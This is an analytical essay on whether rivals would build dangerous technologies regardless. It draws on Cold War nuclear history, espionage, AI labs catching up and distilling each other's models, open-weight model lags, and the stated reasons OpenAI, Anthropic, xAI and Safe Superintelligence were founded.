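When two countries keep the peace because each can destroy the other in retaliation, even a seemingly defensive weapon such as a missile shield weakens the rival's ability to retaliate. It might also encourage its owner to strike first and use the shield against whatever missiles the rival had left. Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense, explained this at a summit in New Jersey in June 1967 to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who was "bemused" according to the National Security Archive.

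McNamara made the argument publicly in San Francisco on 18 September. He described what the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) calls a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon". He said that if the United States built a heavy anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around the whole country, the Soviets would add enough offensive missiles to cancel it out. The previous December, he had privately predicted two decades of escalation that would cost each side $30 billion to $40 billion and leave neither better off.

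Building a weapon can start an action-reaction spiral, in which each side's weapons work prompts more by the other. The Soviets had already begun a missile defense around Moscow when the United States responded, in part, by developing missiles that carried several warheads aimed at separate targets, which a defense would need many more interceptors to stop. In the mid-1960s, planners wanted such measures ready by the time a Soviet defense was working, so they were reacting partly to a system they only expected. The first of these missiles entered American service in 1970, and the Soviets fielded their own a few years later.

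McNamara's speech is also evidence against his theory, because he used it to announce a smaller, $5 billion American ABM system, officially to stop a future Chinese attack. In an August 1967 memorandum to President Johnson, written while McNamara was drafting the speech, Walt Rostow noted that the system could also significantly protect American missiles from the Soviets. Soviet planners had little reason to ignore this added protection.

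### Was there a race at all?

In *Rivals, But No "Race"* (Wohlstetter, 1974), Albert Wohlstetter used his count of American missile forecasts to attack the action-reaction theory. According to that theory, the Americans overestimate future Soviet forces, plan for something even worse, and have already committed themselves to new spending by the time the threat turns out smaller. Wohlstetter argued that since the early 1960s the forecasts had mostly been too low and American spending on strategic forces had fallen. The Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* recounts his view that countries moving in different directions could not be in a race.

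This objection is good against the story he set out, but weaker against the general idea that rivals react to each other. In the stable version of Richardson's equations, if we start at 30 and the rival at 5, our arms fall at a rate of 17.5 a year while the rival's rise at 20 a year, although both sides are reacting exactly as the theory says. Similarly, the Soviet build-up of the late 1960s could have been a late response to the American one of the early 1960s. However, a theory with adjustable delays can fit almost any history, which weakens this defense.

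Colin Gray, another skeptic, agreed with Wohlstetter in *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982) that the phrase "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, but he described each side as "almost desperately attentive" to the other's weapons. In 2021 the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that generally favors stronger American nuclear forces, revived both men's work and complained that critics almost always call American weapons unnecessary and also blame them for whatever the Soviets or Russians build next. The complaint is fair where critics assume that American weapons caused the reaction without looking for evidence.

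Weapons programs may also respond largely to politics at home. In *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, Morton Halperin explained the 1967 decision to deploy anti-ballistic missiles through bureaucratic and domestic politics. A harsher critic in The New York Review of Books called it McNamara's "surrender to Johnson" and a victory for military-industrial interests. Time's *The Missing Card* reported McNamara's remark in San Francisco that new nuclear weapons had "a kind of mad momentum" of their own.

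Domestic pressure has opposite implications depending on whose programme it drives. If Soviet generals and factories would have built more missiles whatever Washington did, American restraint would have achieved little, and the independence premise is roughly true. If American generals and factories drove the American buildup, the Soviet threat was partly an excuse. In Richardson's model, Soviet domestic pressure is part of h and American domestic pressure is part of g, and either can be large while the other is small.

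### How to recognize a provoked program

The sequence of events is the easiest evidence to collect, but it can only rule provocation out, not establish it. A program that began before ours, or before the rival could have expected ours, was not a response to it. The Soviet order of February 1950 came 26 days after Truman's announcement, but it drew on years of earlier work. Official records help more if they show that officials delayed a decision until they had news from abroad, as Beria apparently did.

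A weapons programme can provoke a rival only if the rival also knows about it, and Germany did not know about the American atomic bomb project. Soviet leaders, however, heard about American hydrogen bomb research when few Americans knew of it. An investigator should therefore date the provocation from when the rival learned of the work, which may be years before any public announcement.

A weapon's design can also show why it was built. Multiple warheads, for example, were an obvious answer to missile defenses. A weapon that merely matches ours is harder to interpret, because the rival may have wanted it for prestige or to use against someone else.

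A weapons programme that began as a reaction to a rival can continue after the provocation ends. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed by treaty to limit missile defences to two sites each, which removed much of the original reason for putting multiple warheads on each missile. Both countries kept deploying them. Multiple warheads also let a missile hit more targets, and by then they had supporters who wanted them for that purpose. A government that provokes a rival therefore can't count on undoing the effect by stopping later.

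These tests usually suggest when a rival would build the weapon rather than whether it would. In the case York considered more likely, the Soviets would still have built the superbomb, but two or three years later than they did. Whether such a delay is worth having depends on what a government would do with the extra time.

Provocation also affects the probability used in the decision rule. In that rule, p is the chance that the rival builds the weapon if we abstain, but intelligence agencies usually observe a rival that can see us building. Suppose they correctly estimate that such a rival is 90% likely to build the weapon, and that a third of that likelihood is a reaction to our own programme. Then p is 0.6, which is barely above the threshold of 0.58 in the original example.

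## How the first success makes the next one easier

Our work can also help a rival who doesn't feel threatened by it. The first builder runs many experiments that fail, and later builders can skip many of them. This too undermines the premise that others would build the technology regardless of what we do.

A first success can help followers in four ways. It shows hesitant governments and companies that the technology can be built. The first builder's methods may reach others through publications, leaks or spies. Experienced people can take their skills to a new employer, and suppliers can sell the same equipment to others. Once the product is on the market, followers may be able to study or copy it.

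### The Soviet atomic bomb

In 1940 Georgii Flerov and a colleague discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. According to a Soviet recollection quoted by JF Ptak Science Books, the lack of response from American physicists helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. Flerov came to the same conclusion from the broader lack of fission papers in American journals, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

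In The New York Review of Books, a reviewer of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb thought it unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. Spies had already brought better evidence. Soviet intelligence first heard of Anglo-American talk of a bomb program in September 1941, according to OSTI, and it obtained the Maud Report, in which a British scientific committee concluded that a bomb was feasible. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, the Soviets had until then assumed that nobody could develop such a weapon in the foreseeable future. The secret reports changed that, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of a Soviet effort.

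Nearly four years before anyone exploded a bomb, the Soviet government therefore knew that well-informed rivals thought the project worth trying. This was close to proof that a bomb could be built, and German scientists had no such encouragement.

Hiroshima fully proved that an atomic bomb could work. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the attack, a Soviet decree put a special committee under Lavrenti Beria in charge of a crash program. By then the United States had also published the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project that left out the bomb's design but described which general approaches to producing the fissile material had worked. Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos, had already given the Soviets a detailed description of the design in June. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that historians identified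 another spy there, Oscar Seborer, an engineer who passed on information between 1944 and 1946.

The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was modeled on the American one. Soviet physicists had ideas for a better design, but a copy of a proven design was less likely to fail.

Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviets one or two years. American forecasts roughly fit this estimate, since few Americans knew how much the spies had taken. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 assessment that the Soviets would have a bomb in about 1951. Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had feared German bombs within a year, told a reporter in 1948 that the Soviets would need until at least 1952 and that he wouldn't be surprised if it took them until 1970. But the forecasters were also wrong about how much uranium the Soviets had, so spying can't explain the whole error.

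A shortage of uranium may have limited the Soviet bomb program more than a lack of knowledge did. A country can know exactly how to build a bomb and still have to wait for ore, reactors and plutonium. The Soviets did not have enough uranium to start their first experimental reactor until December 1946, and some of what they used came from stocks they had seized in Germany. If ore was the main limit, they could not make full use of the stolen design for years, and the spies saved less time than the quality of their information suggests. The shortage is a stronger reason to doubt the value of the design than the value of knowing that a bomb could work. The Soviets searched for uranium much harder after Hiroshima, so the American success also helped to ease the shortage.

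### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, before China's first nuclear test, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country with limited resources could design a bomb without secret information. The "Nth country" was the next one to build a bomb. The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, and later added Robert Selden, who continued with Dobson after Pipkorn left. They could use only unclassified sources, but they had the laboratory's computers for calculations.

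The laboratory let them communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because a committee member's surprised expression might have revealed that they were on the right track (National Security Archive, 2025).

The project was meant to last a year but took about three, ending in April 1967 with a hypothetical test of the finished design. The laboratory told Dobson and Selden afterward that their bomb would have worked, with a force of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb. The two physicists thought the wartime scientists had more manpower and experience, but that they themselves had the advantage of two decades of published research and of knowing that a bomb could be built.

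The experiment can't separate these advantages because it had no comparison group of physicists who did not know that a bomb was possible. James Frank, who edited the laboratory's report, also ranked the participants in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have done it.

A design is also far from a weapon. The laboratory's report said that the main expense would be producing plutonium, and a typical estimate for the plants was $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run them. *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) criticizes headlines claiming that the physicists had built an atomic bomb, because making the material and assembling the device safely are much harder than producing a paper design. The physicists also saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without a test.

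### Skills that people can't write down

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that copying a bomb is harder than its published physics suggests, because designing one also takes tacit knowledge. This is knowledge that people have not put into words and perhaps can't, such as how to ride a bicycle. People acquire it through practice or by working beside someone who has it. If all the weapons designers retired without training successors, a later government would have to reinvent much of their craft.

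The Manhattan Project's physicists underestimated how much craft the bomb would require. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, report that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had not expected. The Soviets had excellent physicists, Stalin's full support and Fuchs's description of the American bomb, but still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans. Britain also tried to copy the American bomb and took longer still.

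Calendar time is a poor measure of how hard copying was, though. It includes the years spent producing plutonium, and the Soviet Union was rebuilding after a devastating war. A poorer country that needed four years to do what the richest had done in three may have benefited a great deal from going second. The British case is better evidence for tacit knowledge because several British scientists had worked on the original bomb. They still ran into many practical problems, and their bomb was significantly different. Each had probably learned only part of the work.

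The Nth Country Experiment doesn't refute any of this, since its participants didn't have to make anything. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that someone willing to take shortcuts might put together a crude bomb fairly quickly. Copying a technology therefore seems much easier than inventing it but much harder than reading about it. The first builder makes copying easier by publishing or leaking the explicit knowledge and by training the only people who have the rest. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* asks where aspiring nuclear states would find such people, if not among unemployed Soviet weapons scientists.

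The same reasoning gives some hope of reversing course. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one of several ways to "unmake" a nuclear weapons complex, along with dismantling its materials and institutions.

### How quickly rivals match new AI models

AI companies can copy one another faster than nuclear states could. About a year after OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, companies in China and South Korea announced models of similar size, and Meta gave researchers a comparable one in May 2022. Competitors took less time to match later models.

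Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares AI breakthroughs to the four-minute mile, because after one company succeeds, the others realize they can do it too and put effort into it. For instance, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, though little public information was available.

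The clearest example is o1, which OpenAI previewed in September 2024. It was the first prominent "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked similarly. R1 was open-weight, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth as much computation as training o1, although the figure for o1 is largely a guess.

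*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which the original R1 scored about 12 points below o1 on a composite scale where the best model of the period scored 100. An updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025. The table gives the paper's figures for this and two later cases. The GPT-4 figure is based on *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4.

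| Model to match | Released | First open-weight match | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B | 16 months |
| o1 | September 2024 | DeepSeek R1, updated version | 8.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era of AI. They base this trend on only three eras and used a different set of benchmarks for each. For their own work, they also prefer some closed models to open models that score higher.

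These times do not show how much the leader helped. Cloutier and colleagues note that by mid-2024 every major lab was already publishing research on giving models more computation when they answer. Some rival labs would probably have built reasoning models without o1, perhaps a few months later. A lab that followed quickly may have copied the leader or may already have been close behind, and its speed counts against the independence premise only if it copied.

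### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in early 2025.

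Anthropic describes its evidence, such as account metadata that matched particular researchers, but does not publish the underlying records. It also has a commercial interest in the matter and supports chip export controls, which the accusation helps to justify. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation within a long-running argument over how to distinguish fraud from standard industry practice.

Even if the accusation is true, the copying may not have helped DeepSeek much. Epoch AI thinks distillation might let a company reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less computation, though it calls the evidence patchy. Researchers have distilled R1 into other models using around 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, they would total only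 about 1.2 billion tokens. That could be useful for a narrow purpose, but it would be a small part of what it takes to build a leading model.

Distillation also has limits. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, while one distilled model scored 62.1% and a very small one scored 33.8%. To get strong reasoning, a company probably also has to train its model by trial and error, which requires separate infrastructure and more computation.

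Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the originals. If so, its own progress has given less careful rivals capabilities they would otherwise have reached later. The independence premise then fails, because Anthropic's work affects both how soon rivals build and how recklessly. Anthropic could answer that this results from theft and not from its decision to build, but a builder that expects theft has to consider the consequences when deciding whether to build.

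### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models make a capability available to everyone, including people who could never have built it. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January.

The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag was the time between the two dates. To judge significance, Epoch AI recalculated the scores on many random resamplings of the benchmark results, and treated the leading model as not significantly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of them. This test is generous to open models, and the lag grows to six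 months if the open model's main estimate has to be strictly higher.

The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI had found that open models lagged by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so by this measure they were not catching up.

The true lag is probably longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Companies also hold back some of their best models or release them late. GPT-4, for example, finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

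Open models also lag somewhat further behind in cyberattack skills, where wide access is especially worrying. The British government's AI Security Institute, AISI, found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. The American government's testing center, CAISI, gives no figure in months but judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

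A lag this short affects the decision rule, which was based on the assumption that only the first to build would have the technology. Suppose we come first, but there is a chance q that the rival catches up before our lead has done any good, which raises the loss from 40 to 100. In the original example, the expected loss from building becomes 0.7 × (40 + 60 × q) + 0.3 × 100, or 58 + 42q. If q is one half, the expected loss is 79, and building is the better choice only if p is above 0.79 instead of 0.58. The value of q depends on what a lead of a few months can accomplish.

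### Secrecy, security and chips

The first builder can try to keep its lead by hiding its methods. This worked against Germany during World War II, but not against the Soviet Union, where the absence of published papers was itself a clue. Although the Manhattan Project had a remote site, military censors and laws against spying, at least four Soviet spies got through. AI companies have much less control. Their researchers talk to one another and change employers, sometimes moving to smaller competitors, as some did from OpenAI to the French company Mistral. Epoch AI points out that ideas and people also flow toward the richest companies, so the leader gains from this movement too.

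Keeping methods secret also does little to protect a product that anyone can query. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but it says resellers get around this with networks of accounts. It says one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. A company could stop nearly all distillation by keeping its best model private or offering it only to a few trusted customers, but it would give up much of the revenue that pays for the next model.

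Restricting physical inputs looks more promising, because a chip can't be copied by querying it, as a model can. Since October 2022 the United States has limited exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI doubts that copying and distillation can make up for such a difference. Even a company that instantly understood a new model would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader moved further ahead. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

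Anthropic adds that distillation makes Chinese progress look more independent than it is, which leads people to wrongly conclude that export controls have failed. It also argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. Both points are plausible, but the first is hard to test because nobody outside the companies knows how much the distilled data contributed.

The United States and Britain tried something similar with uranium in the 1940s by buying up much of the known high-grade ore, but the Soviets found other ore. China can likewise smuggle chips, rent computing power abroad or learn to make better chips at home. Epoch AI expects that the gap won't narrow much for two or three years but is much less sure about the longer run.

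The chip controls may also have strengthened China's resolve. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes them as one of two American shocks to Chinese developers in the autumn of 2022, the other being OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT the following month. Chinese labs then rushed to produce their own models, but the two shocks came so close together that it is hard to know how much each contributed.

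## Why the founders of frontier AI companies said they had to build

Several leading AI companies began as a reaction to another one. Elon Musk and Sam Altman started OpenAI in 2015 because they did not want Google, which had bought the London company DeepMind, to build AGI first. People who left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk later started xAI in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

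| Company | Feared rival | What its founders asserted | Why they would be safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010 | None in particular | AGI was possible and worth building | They worried about its risks when few others did |
| OpenAI, 2015 | Google and DeepMind | Rival, ranking and no-alternative premises | A nonprofit would put safety first and share the benefits |
| Anthropic, 2021 | Less careful developers | Rival and no-alternative premises, and a weak ranking premise | It would study the most capable models and act on what it found |
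| xAI, 2023 | Google and OpenAI | Rival and ranking premises | An AI that sought the truth would value humanity |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Companies with products to sell | Mainly the ranking premise | It would have no product deadlines |

None of these founders claimed that their work would leave their rivals' pace unchanged. Anthropic's discussed the problem most openly.

### DeepMind, and the fear of Google

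Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind when few researchers took AGI seriously, so they could hardly argue that a rival was about to build it. They mostly argued that a machine that could think might help solve nearly every other problem. Legg also said in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century, and the founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google in 2014. DeepMind later became the rival that OpenAI's founders cited in their own case for building AGI.

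Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, first filed in 2024, made many of the founders' emails public. In a May 2015 email, Altman said someone other than Google should build AI first and suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he sent Musk a plan, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. The mission was "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it when it was unclear what would be good for the world. Musk replied that he agreed with all of it.

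In the same plan, the two men gave little weight to alternatives. Altman had been preparing an open letter on regulation but proposed holding it back until the lab was under way. The released emails also contain little about trying to make DeepMind safer from within, although lawyers chose which emails to release, and the founders may have discussed it elsewhere.

Altman's emails don't explain why Google would be worse, but Musk has done so many times. According to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026), he told the court that he had asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. He said Page answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for objecting. Musk wanted "the opposite of Google", which to him meant an open-source nonprofit. This is Musk's account of an old quarrel, but newspapers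 have described a similar argument in front of party guests, so his concern about Google was probably more than a pretext.

Musk had less basis for his fear of DeepMind itself. In February 2016 he wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He offered no evidence that Hassabis held such a philosophy. A few days earlier he had guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, adding that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". Cold War analysts justified worst-case estimates the same way, and the reasoning is flawed in both cases because it assumes the extra competition does no harm.

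Google was ahead. Musk testified that it had all the money, computers and talent (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Altman testified that he almost didn't start OpenAI because catching up looked hopeless (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Google's lead supports the premise that a rival would build the technology anyway, but it weakens the case for pre-empting that rival, which depends on a fair chance of getting there first.

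### The founders fall out

By 2017 the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise more money, and they began to fear one another. That September, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who ran the technical work, wrote to Musk that they shared his worry that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and so it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. They also told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgment and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. Altman testified in 2026 that the founders had asked Musk what would happen to OpenAI if he died while controlling it, and that Musk said he might pass it on to his children.

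This matters for the ranking premise because L_U, the expected loss from the technology in our hands, depends on who controls our company when the technology arrives. Less than two years after starting OpenAI, its founders could not agree on who should control it. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, then voted to bring him back and said he regretted dismissing him.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. Three weeks earlier, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, had emailed him a warning about the independence premise. Karpathy wrote that Google could copy any published advance almost immediately and apply it with far more computers. If OpenAI kept publishing but couldn't seriously compete, it "might in fact be making things worse" by helping Google "for free". Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly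 right". He wanted OpenAI to grow much faster, perhaps by attaching itself to Tesla, rather than close or stop publishing.

By the end of that year, Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless it changed dramatically and spent billions a year. OpenAI did change, with money from Microsoft, and caught up. Google was a strong competitor, but its lead was much less secure than Musk believed.

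Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, testified about Musk's farewell meeting with staff. Musk said he wanted to go his own way and move faster toward AGI, and several of the safety staff asked what would happen if he started a race. Achiam told him that a race was an "unsafe proposition", and Musk called him a "jackass". Achiam is a witness friendly to OpenAI and holds more than $10 million of its shares, but his account shows that people inside the company were already making the main objection to founding another one, that it could start a race.

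Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury rejected his claims in May 2026 after two hours, but only because he had sued too late. The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had kept to its founding purpose.

### The promise to stop competing

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. In a draft announcement from March 2019, OpenAI added that it would merge with such an organization even if its own investors got nothing.

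The promise follows from the argument for building. Someone who builds AGI only to keep less trustworthy people from getting it first should be glad to stop once a trustworthy team is ahead. The promise could also make a race safer. In one case in Armstrong and colleagues' model, five teams run a 60% risk of disaster, and a merger of two of them would lower it to 50%.

But OpenAI can easily escape this promise. It decides whether a competitor shares its values, and its founders had trouble judging whether they shared each other's values. The condition may also never apply in a close race, when racing is most dangerous, because two companies that are both a year from AGI can each deny that the other will get there "before we do".

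OpenAI appears never to have invoked the promise. It came closest in November 2023, when the board that had just dismissed Altman reportedly approached Anthropic about a merger. That approach arose from a leadership crisis, not from a judgment that Anthropic was close to AGI, and no merger followed.

It is unclear whether the promise still stands. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published that April, sets out five principles for the company but neither repeats nor withdraws the promise. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside, which goes further than the document does. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going on. That would be a joint pause, whereas the Charter requires OpenAI to stop competing.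 He also promises to be open about when and why the company's principles change, which should include explaining what has happened to this one.

Other evidence is mixed. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that in 2024 OpenAI cut its formal mission statement to a single sentence that does not mention safety. But when OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required its directors to consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The Charter counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps someone else build beneficial AGI, so directors who wanted to keep the promise could argue that doing so would serve the mission.

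Altman now describes the danger differently than he did in 2015, when he proposed building AGI first and letting five people decide what to do with it. In April 2026 he wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" about it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer is for nobody to have the ring.

### Anthropic and the need to be at the frontier

Anthropic's founders put less weight on who should win. The company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) rests mainly on the claim that useful safety research requires the most capable models, and therefore a company that can build them and will put safety first. It gives several reasons. The worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI models argue against each other so that a person can judge them. Researchers also need to see how a method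 changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will require using them.

Anthropic presented the rival premise as a forecast. The computation used for the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and the company expected progress to continue whether or not anyone wanted it to. It said it would prefer a slower transition, taking centuries, but had to prepare for the one it expected. Another statement of its position, quoted by the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika, describes a "calculated bet" that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier. The commenter disputes the ranking premise, replying that the real danger is the rich and powerful keeping the technology to themselves.

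Anthropic admitted that its plan could backfire. It wrote that it must make "every effort" to avoid speeding up dangerous technology, but could not be so cautious that the most careful researchers studied only outdated systems. To limit the harm, it generally did not publish research that made models more capable. It also trained a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for research, releasing Claude only after others had narrowed the gap. By waiting, Anthropic lost the market to OpenAI, which launched ChatGPT in the meantime.

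People disagree about how long this restraint was meant to last. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, and the writer Gwern Branwen both left conversations with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believing that the company would not advance the frontier of what publicly available models could do. Some employees have said that this was a strategic priority at the time and never a commitment. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said advanced the frontier, and its later models have done so routinely.

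The claim that safety research needs frontier models is partly right. An outsider who can only send questions to a model can't change how the company trains it, and the company decides who gets access. But the claim is weaker than it was in 2023, because the best open-weight models are now only months behind the frontier and anyone can study their internals. Anthropic therefore has to show that studying models a few months more advanced is worth the competitive pressure it adds by building them. It might be, if the worst problems appear suddenly. Safety researchers also can't count on other companies continuing to release strong open-weight models.

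Staying at the frontier also costs money, which comes from customers. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* argues that commercial scale increasingly brings the safety mission into conflict with revenue, but also notes that Anthropic refused to relax its limits on military use even though this led to a dispute with the American government.

In January 2026, Amodei argued more strongly that rivals would build powerful AI anyway. In his essay "The Adolescence of Technology", he called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that the formula for powerful AI was so simple that it almost emerged by itself from enough data and computation, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the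 essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read Amodei's argument as a commitment to racing that rules out trying to do much else. By September, however, Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down.

If the formula is that simple, Anthropic's work reveals little that others would not soon find, and the independence premise is stronger than critics think. But someone had to show that the formula worked. According to Anthropic's own history, several of its future founders did so in 2019, when they found how predictably models improve with size, and the same team then led the training of GPT-3. Other companies soon built models that were as large.

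### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, then announced xAI in July. At its launch he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. He claimed his approach would be safer because an AI devoted to understanding the universe would find humanity too interesting to destroy. He gave little reason to think that curiosity would protect anyone, and people treat many animals badly despite being curious about them.

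The trial exposed how awkward Musk's position was. When his lawyers wanted to question a witness about human extinction, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers remarked that it was "ironic" that Musk was building a company in the same field despite those risks. Asked why he had used OpenAI's models in training xAI's if he thought them dangerous, he said it was standard practice to use other AIs "to validate your AI". He had insisted that OpenAI stay a charity, but he defended xAI's structure by saying that for-profit companies can benefit society. All of this is compatible with a sincere belief that he would be the safest owner, but it gives outsiders very little evidence for checking that belief.

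Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said in their founding statement that a safe superintelligence was the company's only goal and product. They planned to raise its capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and said their business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. The implied rivals were companies that had to sell products every quarter, probably including the one Sutskever had just left. The plan removes one source of haste but doesn't address the fear that someone else will finish first, which causes the haste in every model of a race discussed so far.

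### Being first and being near the front

OpenAI's original plan and Safe Superintelligence's both aim at building the decisive system, so both depend on the premise that the technology would do less harm in these founders' hands than in their rivals'. Anthropic, and OpenAI in its Charter, also make a more modest claim, that it is enough for a careful company among the leaders to make the eventual winner safer, through research the winner can copy or standards it has to match. The Charter says OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge" because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough, but it accepts that somebody else may build AGI.

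That is easier to believe, but it puts more weight on the independence premise. Suppose our company will never come first and the rival is certain to build. Our influence cuts the expected loss by a fraction f, and the extra competition raises it by a fraction h. The loss changes from L_R to L_R × (1 − f) × (1 + h), so entering the race helps only if

(1 − f) × (1 + h) < 1

If competition increases the danger by a quarter, our influence has to remove more than a fifth of the new total to reduce the danger overall. If the rival might not build at all, but we would eventually build a system just as dangerous, then p, the probability that the rival builds, must be greater than (1 − f) × (1 + h), where f is the fraction of the danger our influence removes and h is the fraction competition adds. If f is 0.3 and h is 0.25, p must be above 0.875.

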